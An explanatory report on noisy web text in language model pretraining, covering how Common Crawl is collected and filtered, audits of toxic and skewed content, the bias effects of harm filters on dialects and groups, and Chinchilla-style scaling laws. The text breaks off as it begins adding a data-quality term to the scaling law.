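# Noisy web data in language model pretraining: diminishing returns, bias, toxicity and the cost of alignment

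## How a web crawl becomes training data

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, when developers train it on a collection of text (a corpus) of trillions of words. Nobody could write or check that much text by hand, so most open corpora start from automated copies of the public web. Those copies contain encyclopaedia articles and news, but also unwanted text, such as spam, insults, stereotypes and falsehoods, which researchers call noise. Researchers disagree about how much noise harms a model and whether it makes the model harder to turn into a safe assistant afterwards.

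### Pretraining and post-training

Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the quantity to maximise as

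*L* = Σᵢ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ₋ₖ, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where *u*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, *k* is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the parameters. Papers usually report the same quantity averaged per token and with its sign reversed. That is the loss, and lower is better. If a text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that token contributes 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it contributes about 0.11. The formula has no term for truth or decency. A model lowers its loss by predicting a spam page well, just as it does with a physics lecture.

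Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions as if it were writing a quiz. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, defines the term broadly, as everything developers do to a model after the initial training on the pretraining corpus. Three methods matter most here:

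- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example requests paired with good answers. The model still predicts the next token, but the text now shows an assistant doing what a user asked.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with no separate model to score them.
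- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can come from a second model fitted to human ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

Developers use these methods to align a model, which means making it behave as they intend. Van Duijn and colleagues estimate that pretraining a large commercial model takes months, while fine-tuning for a new task takes minutes to hours.

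### What Common Crawl collects

Most open corpora trace back to Common Crawl, a small California non-profit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, to give outsiders the kind of web data that only large search companies had. For the Mozilla report *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer. The archive then held about 9.5 petabytes, and each monthly crawl added captures of three to five billion pages. Nearly all of it is HTML, the code behind a web page, without images.

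Common Crawl takes a sample of pages from each web domain and never copies a whole site, not even Wikipedia. The size of the sample depends on a score called harmonic centrality, which is the sum of 1/*d* over all other domains, where *d* is the number of links it takes to get from that domain to the one being scored. A domain one link away adds 1, and a domain two links away adds a half. Common Crawl chose this measure because its engineers think it resists spam better than the alternatives. The measure also tends to exclude sites that few others link to, which Baack expects to affect digitally marginalised communities most.

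Common Crawl also misses pages whose owners block its crawler with a file called robots.txt. Facebook and the *New York Times* block it from most or all of their pages. The crawler runs from the United States, so a site with several language versions may serve it the English one. Common Crawl's crawl engineer rejects the common claim that the archive contains the entire web and calls its share of all existing pages "very, very small."

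Common Crawl mostly leaves the pages it collects as they are. It deliberately keeps hate speech because researchers who measure it need examples, and it expects users of the archive to do their own filtering. Spam is the exception because networks of linked junk pages can trap the crawler, so staff watch for them and intervene manually. The director also told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would be worse, since it would include more low-ranked pages and more junk.

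### Four kinds of noise

The word "noise" covers four very different kinds of text. Junk text carries almost no information, such as "cheap tyres best tyres buy tyres tyres near you." Toxic text is rude, hateful or threatening, such as a forum comment telling a newcomer that "your kind should be run out of town." Skewed text over-represents some groups, views or associations. Ten thousand short stories in which every nurse is a woman and every engineer a man would be skewed, even if no single story were objectionable. False text gets the facts wrong, often in good prose, as in a health article that recommends antibiotics for influenza.

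A rule that counts repeated phrases will catch the tyre page but miss the threat and the health article, which are both fluent English. It will also miss the skew, which appears only across many stories. A filter that examines documents one at a time cannot detect that skew, and may add to it by removing some groups' writing more often than others'. Evidence that models cope well with one kind of noise is therefore weak evidence that they cope well with the rest.

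### A page's route into a corpus

When a crawler saves a web page with a recipe, the file can also contain a menu bar, a cookie notice, advertisements and readers' comments.

The first step is to extract text from the HTML of the crawled pages. Common Crawl supplies plain text, but EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, did its own extraction for its corpus The Pile because the supplied text contained so much clutter, such as navigation menus. Most corpus builders run a single extraction program over the whole crawl. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports that running several in parallel yields significantly more text at the same model performance, and that the choice of program matters most for tables and code. For example, one program could preserve a recipe's table of ingredients while another scrambles it.

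Next, a small classifier estimates the page's language. Most of the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl keep only English. Simple rules then remove likely junk. A repetition rule, introduced with the language model Gopher, drops a document if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short word sequences are duplicates. A stop-word rule drops documents, such as bare lists of ingredients, that contain fewer than two occurrences of very common English words ("the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with").

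Deduplication removes exact copies of a document and, with looser settings, near-copies. Crawl data contains many copies because about half the pages in each crawl have already appeared in an earlier one, and because websites copy each other. Builders deduplicate partly to keep a model from memorising text that appears hundreds of times in its training data.

A quality filter then scores the remaining pages. Builders typically train a classifier to distinguish a reference collection they consider good from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that score above a threshold. EleutherAI's reference collection consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times, and it set the threshold to get a corpus of the size it needed. "Quality" here means resemblance to a chosen sample, and the resemblance required can depend on how many tokens the builder wants. Baack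 objects that Reddit's users, who are mostly white and male, are not representative of any population, so a filter based on their taste can skew the data while removing junk. Many pipelines also run harm filters, which target content such as pornography and hate speech.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text remains after these steps. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token pool of text extracted from all Common Crawl pages from before 2023. They ran each of the first three filters separately on the full sample. The last two rows are complete recipes modelled on two well-known open corpora.

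| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English detection alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb recipe (the three above plus similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline recipe (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The 98% removed in the last row includes good text in other languages, such as well-written Japanese articles, because the language test makes the largest single cut. Among text that passes as English, the shares imply that nearly half survives the rest of the RefinedWeb recipe and about 7% survives all the filters. The filters also overlap heavily, since the same pages often fail several of them. A Japanese article, for example, fails the language test and also lacks English stop words. If the first three filters acted independently, together they would leave about 6% of the tokens, yet the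 RefinedWeb recipe adds further rules and still leaves 13%.

Mohri and colleagues report that DCLM-Baseline keeps roughly 1% of the whole of Common Crawl, compared with 2.1% in the small sample. Deduplication probably explains part of the gap, since two copies of a page will rarely both end up in a sample that small.

### Mixing, and the Marin pipeline

Most developers combine web pages with code, books, scientific papers and other sources, and decide how often each appears in training. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, pretrained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-written data, including web text and public code.

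Marin, a project that develops its models in public, has the most fully documented recent pipeline. The team started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Most of the data comes from a few large collections by other organisations, which draw on Common Crawl and similar archives.

According to the post's summary, deduplication removed 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8% of the total, and 2.33 billion documents, about 12%. The other cleaning step, which deletes documents that contain answers to benchmark tests, removed just 13.66 billion tokens. About 23.1 trillion tokens remained. A caption states that the pipeline "removes most tokens during deduplication," which is true only if it means most of the tokens removed, not most of the corpus. The 8% is not an estimate of how repetitive the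 raw web is, because Marin's sources had already been through other people's pipelines.

Marin then sorted the documents into 200 buckets, by topic and quality, instead of filtering them again. An embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, was used to assign every document to one of 40 topics. A quality scorer assigned it to one of five bands, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. To decide how heavily to sample from each bucket, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the 200 sampling weights. The team then used the regression to guide the final mixture.

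Under this scheme, a poor document can be sampled less often instead of removed, while a very good one may be repeated many times. Held's reason for keeping some low-quality text is that much of the text a model processes in use will also be messy. The scheme's weakness is that the weights depend on the benchmarks. If a kind of noise does not affect those scores, the regression provides no basis for sampling it less.

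Marin's largest model finished pretraining on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) records that the team changed the data mix during the run.

### How much to filter, and what

Major models rarely train on an unfiltered crawl, so the practical question is how much text to remove and what kinds. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of Common Crawl. He reports that builders never use the raw archive directly. Some developers disclose nothing about their data, so the true number of users is probably higher, and outsiders cannot check how those developers filter.

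Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public corpus and each year's published model design, from 2019 to 2025. Better corpora made training 12 times as compute-efficient over that period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gain from better corpora can't be attributed to filtering alone, because the newer corpora also came from broader scrapes. The tests were also fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice.

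Recent work has moved towards keeping more of the data. Su, Kong and colleagues, in *Nemotron-CC*, point out that corpora such as DCLM achieved their benchmark gains by discarding 90% of the data, which leaves too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. They combined several quality classifiers, relied less on simple rules and had a model rephrase some of the text. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, replaces both extraction and filtering with a language model that follows a written description of useful training text. This yields 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC from the same pages, and models trained on the result are up to 12.9% better at predicting test text. So the stricter pipeline had been discarding a lot of usable writing along with the junk. Prediction scores don't measure whether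 it had also been removing insults and falsehoods that a builder would want gone. Mohri and colleagues go furthest, arguing that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

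## How much harmful text the corpora hold, and what harm filters remove

Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech, which leaves corpus builders to decide what to remove. Several teams have measured how much there is, and their estimates for Common Crawl alone range from 0.2% to 6.4% of pages. Most of that gap seems to come from what each team counted as harmful and where it set the cut-off, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows how the harmful text was detected.

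### What the audits counted

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's release of November and December 2020. Filtering by language left them with 5.8 million pages, which they searched for hate speech in three ways:

- A list of slurs and insults flagged 6.38% of pages, counting only pages with at least three hits.
- DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%.
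- HateSonar, a simpler statistical classifier trained on forum posts and tweets, flagged 4.02%.

The detectors flagged similar totals but often different pages. The word list found racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories, while many of DELIMIT's hits were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word-list figure also depends heavily on the threshold. At least one listed term appeared on 17.8% of pages, but ten or more appeared on only 1.2%. Sexual text was measured only with a word list, which matched 2.4% of pages at a threshold of one hit and 0.7% at ten.

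Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. They used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 (a filtered version of the April 2019 crawl) and FineWeb (a newer filtered corpus). For each of five kinds of harm, the model labelled a page safe, topical or toxic. For example, a history of race riots or a clinical guideline on eating disorders is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

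| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic in any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical in any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

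C4 and FineWeb were both filtered for sexual and hateful keywords. Their share of toxic sexual pages is less than half that of the raw crawl, but their share of hateful pages is slightly higher. This is because quality filters removed many shopping pages, so everything else, including news, health advice and hate, makes up more of what remains. FineWeb has almost as much toxic text as the raw crawl, largely because of the self-harm category. In that category, extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts account for 91% of the toxic pages across the three sources.

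Luccioni and Viviano found something similar when they tested a quality filter that ranks pages by how predictable they are to a model trained on text such as Wikipedia. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.08% of the best-ranked third and 1.98% of the worst-ranked third. The ranking hardly helped with hate speech. DELIMIT flagged 5.8% of the best third and 5.7% of the worst. Pornographic pages are often keyword lists, which a quality filter would remove as junk, but a racist essay can pass the filter because it is written in good English.

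Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, replaced the yes-or-no label with a harm score from 0 to 5. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score a subset of FineWeb. A page with mild profanity such as "damn" gets a 1, one with stereotypes or non-graphic sexual content gets a 3, and one with hate speech, threats or instructions for a crime gets a 5. The researchers also propose that every new corpus come with a "data safety report card" showing how its scores are distributed and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens.

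The distribution is more useful than a single percentage because it shows what each possible cut-off would remove. The phrase counts are much cruder. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline", "give up" and "do it yourself", so helpline pages and home-improvement guides add to the count.

These audits mostly concern toxic text. Mendu and colleagues' ideological category covers some misinformation, but it targets malicious disinformation, so a page that gives wrong medical advice in good faith could pass as safe. Auditing for skew instead requires counts across many documents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports such counts for C4. In paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% of the words with a positive or negative tone were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mention "Arab". Dodge and colleagues also found that 51.3%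 of 175,000 randomly chosen pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, hosted 3.4% as many as the United States.

### Why the shares differ so much

Even with a single classifier, the share of C4 counted as toxic depends heavily on the cut-off. Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments, gives a text a score between 0 and 1, which its developers intend as the probability that the text is toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more. They also filtered C4 at three lower cut-offs, which removed 15% of documents at 0.2, 43% at 0.1 and 78% at 0.05. The strictest cut-off removes even a document that the classifier rates as having a one in ten chance of being toxic.

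Estimates also depend on how harm is defined. Mendu and colleagues found 2.1% of C4 toxic, more than three times the Perspective figure, partly because they looked for drug sales, extreme diets and conspiracy theories as well as abuse. Yet their broader method found hate speech in only 0.2% of Common Crawl, while Luccioni and Viviano found it in 4% to 6%. The crawls date from different years, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of twenty times or more. Missed pages don't explain it either, because the GPT-4o prompt found 61% of the hateful pages in a hand-labelled test, and correcting for that would only raise 0.2% to about 0.3%. Even adding the topical pages on hate and violence brings the total to only 1.4%.

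The most likely explanation is that many of the pages flagged in 2021 quoted abuse, reported on it, or used a listed word innocently. Luccioni and Viviano required three hits because they knew that word lists produce many false alarms. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of how much text promotes hatred, though it relies on one model's labels and a test set of 491 pages.

### How each kind of filter works, and how it fails

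The filter that needs the least computation checks a page's address against a list of blocked sites and drops the page if its site is listed, without examining the text. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which introduces a version of the OSCAR corpus, uses the UT1 blocklist to identify adult content. Schools are the list's usual users, and they use it to control internet access. People and automated crawlers both add to the list, its maintainer updates it two or three times a week, and its adult section has about 3.7 million entries.

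Such a list works well for sites that exist to publish pornography. It misses sites not yet reported and harmful pages on respectable sites, such as a local news story with a threat in the comments. It can also remove a lot of harmless text at once. UT1's adult lists include sites that host user posts, including several social networks, and blocking a whole domain for its adult posts removes all its harmless ones too.

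Word lists do look at the text, but only one word at a time. C4's builders dropped every document containing any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which its authors had written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex". Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this step, so the two versions can be compared:

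| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. A single listed word is enough to remove a document, and longer texts have more chances to contain one, so a novel or a court judgment is much more likely to be removed than a product description.

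Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The filter also misses hateful text that contains no listed word, so it would keep the forum comment that "your kind should be run out of town."

A small classifier scores a passage on all its words together, so it can in principle tell a medical use of "sex" from a pornographic one. Researchers measure its accuracy by precision, the share of flagged pages that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful pages that it flags. On Mendu and colleagues' hand-labelled pages, Perspective API had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of the toxic pages.

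One reason is that Perspective was trained on short comments, mostly about insults, but was used to score whole web pages on topics as varied as smuggling and fasting. Mendu and colleagues split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score of any piece. This keeps the rest of a long page from diluting a toxic passage, but it also makes false alarms more likely on long harmless pages.

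Older classifiers do worse still. Maini and colleagues tested several on FineWeb pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored. Among pages with a score of 3 or more, the profanity checker used to filter The Pile caught 9%, and Llama Guard, a newer safety classifier from Meta, caught 26%. These figures exaggerate how bad the tools are in general, because they measure agreement with another model's labels and Llama Guard is usually used to check chatbot conversations. They still show that a builder who runs such a tool over web pages should expect most of the moderately unsafe ones to remain.

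Small classifiers also pick up biases from the comments they are trained on. Insults aimed at gay users often contain the word "gay", so a classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this effect for identity terms, and others that found higher toxicity scores for text in African American English.

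Large language models handle context better. The GPT-4o prompt reached a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 on the same hand-labelled pages, but it often failed to distinguish news stories that report a hateful statement from pages that endorse one. The prompt also works poorly with other models. Its recall fell to 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model.

Smaller models often overestimate how harmful a page is. When Maini and colleagues had small open models score FineWeb pages for harm, one gave a 4 out of 5 to a student's account of building motorised sunglasses, citing "potential radiation exposure", a reference to sunlight. Another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for preschool children, citing "illegal activity".

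Developers are unlikely to run a model as large as GPT-4o over trillions of tokens, so they usually have a large model label a sample and then train a small one to imitate it. Mendu and colleagues did this with about 250,000 pages and a model of 149 million parameters. The small model agreed well with the large one overall (precision 0.88, recall 0.81), but much less on hate and violence (0.59 and 0.44). It also inherited the large model's difficulty with news reports.

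Maini and colleagues scored each page with both a small classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, and used the higher score. Together the two scorers caught 95% of pages that deserved a 1 or more, compared with 77% and 89% on their own. The researchers accepted more false alarms on pages that deserved a 0 because they wanted as little unsafe text as possible in the clean part of their data.

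### What a small error rate costs at web scale

False alarms matter so much because harmless documents vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 1% of a billion-document corpus is harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000,000 | 990,000,000 |
| Removed | 8,000,000 | 19,800,000 |
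| Kept | 2,000,000 | 970,200,000 |

The filter cuts the share of harmful documents from 1% to 0.2%, but 71% of the 27.8 million documents it removes are harmless. To lower that 71% to 11%, the builder would need a classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless document in a thousand.

A standard test can hide this problem. The same classifier has a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the documents are harmful, but 29% on the billion documents. The hand-labelled pages that Mendu and colleagues used have the same weakness in a milder form, because up to a third of them are toxic, while only about 4% of Common Crawl pages got that label. Their precision of 0.87 is therefore weak evidence of precision on the web as a whole. If the prompt wrongly flags even 1% of harmless pages, about a quarter of the pages they counted as toxic in Common Crawl are false alarms.

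The harmless text that a filter wrongly removes is rarely spread evenly. If it were, losing 2% would hardly matter, because web text is plentiful. But suppose 1% of the harmless documents are in one dialect, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of that dialect's documents. The overall false-alarm rate rises only from 2% to about 2.2%, so a builder who checks just the average would not notice the dialect's loss.

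### Who loses text

Dodge and colleagues found that the word list used to filter C4 removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The model used to identify dialects learned them from tweets and may treat slang and swearing as signs of African American English, so it may have labeled some documents as African American English because they were ruder. The dialect was also rare in C4 before filtering. The removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% of documents then, compared with 0.07% afterward, so the filter was not the main reason for its rarity.

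Of the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to get a document removed by the word list. They read 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. So the list mostly removed what its users wanted gone, but it also removed a good part of the ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

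Such losses of text also affect the models trained on the filtered data. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the full C4 and others on the three versions filtered with Perspective. When each model generated 25 continuations of a toxic prompt, at least one scored above 0.5 for toxicity 87% of the time for the unfiltered model and 41% for the most strictly filtered one. The filtered models also had a higher loss, meaning worse predictions, especially for text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

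The gains were also smaller than the scores implied. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as highly toxic. Much of the remaining "toxicity" was classifier error, and stricter filtering on the same score would mostly have removed more harmless text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that other detoxification methods also made models worse at understanding and continuing African American English, and traces this to biased labels in the data used to define toxicity.

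Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same pages. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 release and linked the people named in them to a database of gender and origin. For four of the filters, the table gives the share of text mentioning each group that the filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities in Western ones.

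| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Profanity checker used for The Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter (resemblance to pages shared on Reddit) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the profanity checker removed text about women roughly two to four times as often as text about men. Perspective removed text about both groups at almost the same rate, and the quality filter, which removed far more text than any harm filter, took out more text about men. The paper's conclusion that filtering affects women most therefore holds only for the word list and the profanity checker.

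A filter's effect on the corpus depends on how much text it removes and how unevenly it removes it. Women made up 21.5% of the people mentioned before filtering. If mentions disappear in proportion to the removed text, the word list lowers that share to about 21.2%, and the quality filter raises it to about 24.7%. The method covers only people prominent enough for Wikipedia, so it cannot show what happens to writing by or about everyone else.

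The best-documented case of a filter making a model more biased comes from image generation. Before training DALL·E 2, which generates images from text, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filters made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. When asked for "a ceo", a test model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, and one trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected two causes: the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

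OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight. If a filter removes three quarters of the dog pictures in a collection and half of the cat pictures, counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without naming every category, OpenAI trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. An image judged 80% likely to be from the unfiltered collection got a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

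The same weighting would work for text, but only if enough examples survive filtering. Where a filter has removed nearly all of a group's writing, the model would train repeatedly on the same few documents.

OpenAI set its filters for DALL·E 2 to catch nearly every image that broke its rules, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to remove what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which broke no rule. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes looser general filters for sex and violence, with narrower ones added for graphic sexual and hateful images. This change left more training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

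### What developers do now

Language model developers rarely publish this much about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that openness had peaked and then declined. Developers of early models such as BERT (2018) applied no harm filter to sources like Wikipedia and books. A later group of developers published both their filters and their data. Most of the recent reports in the survey contain a sentence or two about harm filters. The reports for ten of the surveyed models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no harm filter for pretraining data.

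Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) continues that pattern. Beam is an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its developers filtered out "not safe for work" content and removed sensitive personal information. They plan to add detectors for individual harms, which suggests they used none on Beam's data. If "not safe for work" mainly means sexual content, as it usually does, the filter targets about half of the toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl, but less than a quarter of those they found in FineWeb. Most of Beam's safety training comes after pretraining.

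In its paragraph on harm filtering, Reflection AI doesn't report how much text the filter removed or how often it was wrong. It is much more exact elsewhere, reporting that deduplication and quality filtering cut English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. For a detector of garbled repetition in scanned documents, it gives a precision of 89.5%, a recall of 92.0% and a false-alarm rate on clean pages of 0.06%. Its engineers gathered extra examples of the rare failures to test on, then weighted the results to match the real corpus. The same method would work for a harm filter.

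Marin's own cleaning removed only duplicates and benchmark answers, so the builders of its source datasets did most of its harm filtering, using the word lists and classifiers they chose.

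## Why each further token of web text adds less

Every filter leaves a developer with less text to train on. How much that matters depends on what the model would have learned from the removed text and on how much other text there is. A billion extra tokens improve a model a lot if its training corpus is small, and hardly at all if it is very large. Researchers estimate this effect with scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting loss that are fitted to the results of many training runs.

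### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The formula they fitted takes its name from Chinchilla, the larger model they built to test their conclusions:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

- *L* is the loss, averaged per token.
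- *N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Text is partly unpredictable, and nobody can be sure how "My favourite colour is" will continue.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text, once.
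- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers chose, along with *E*, to fit their results.

The 2022 paper gives *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *E* = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.083 + 0.163 + 1.69, or about 1.94.

With these constants, the data term *B*/*D*^β is about 0.179 at 1 trillion tokens, 0.094 at 10 trillion and 0.049 at 100 trillion. Going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.085, but the next 90 trillion tokens lower it by only 0.045. Each doubling of the data cuts the data term by about 18%. An extra token at 10 trillion lowers the loss one-nineteenth as much as an extra token at 1 trillion.

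This decline probably happens because common words and grammar appear in almost every document, so a model learns them early. Later text mostly helps with rarer things, such as the name of a small town's mayor, each of which appears in only a few documents. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite a theoretical limit for this kind of training, which is that the formula's data term shrinks no faster than 1/√*D*. Even at that limit, doubling the data would cut the term by only 29%.

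The law also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute, which is roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, between a larger model and more text. The best split is about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

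Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta's Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,875. Its developers accepted small gains from each extra token because a small model is cheap to run once trained.

### What later refits changed

The 2022 constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of points off a published chart. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got different constants, for two reasons. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original team later confirmed that its fitting software had also stopped too early.

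Even before the refit, there was reason to doubt the 2022 constants, which imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best. Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods suggested about 20, and the refit also gives about 20.

| Data term *B*/*D*^β | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded β | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 trillion tokens | 0.179 | 0.157 | 0.085 |
| At 10 trillion tokens | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
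| At 100 trillion tokens | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| Cut from doubling the data | 18% | 18% | 22% |

The refit has *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366, and it raises *E* from 1.69 to 1.82. It therefore predicts a smaller gain from more text. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, unlimited further data would lower the loss by 0.094 under the printed constants but by only 0.037 under the refit.

These figures are rough. The standard error on *B* is 1,293, more than half its value. The fitting method starts its search from a grid of values that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls entirely heuristic. Above all, the largest training runs behind the formula used 500 billion tokens, so every loss figure in the table is an extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested such extrapolation by fitting the formula to part of the original data and predicting the rest,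 and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the two grew. The figures for 100 trillion tokens are best taken as showing only the direction of the curve.

The advice to grow models and data together has held up better than the fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this is because the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute only to the extent that the exponents α and β differ, and they are nearly equal. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar scaling on web text from C4 and on computer code.

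### Adding noise to the law

In the Chinchilla law, a token of spam counts the same as a token from a physics lecture. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a score *Q* for the quality of the data:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D*^β *Q*^γ) + *E*

*Q* is 1 for clean data and approaches 0 as the data gets worse. The exponent γ sets how much poor quality raises the loss. When *Q* is 1, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

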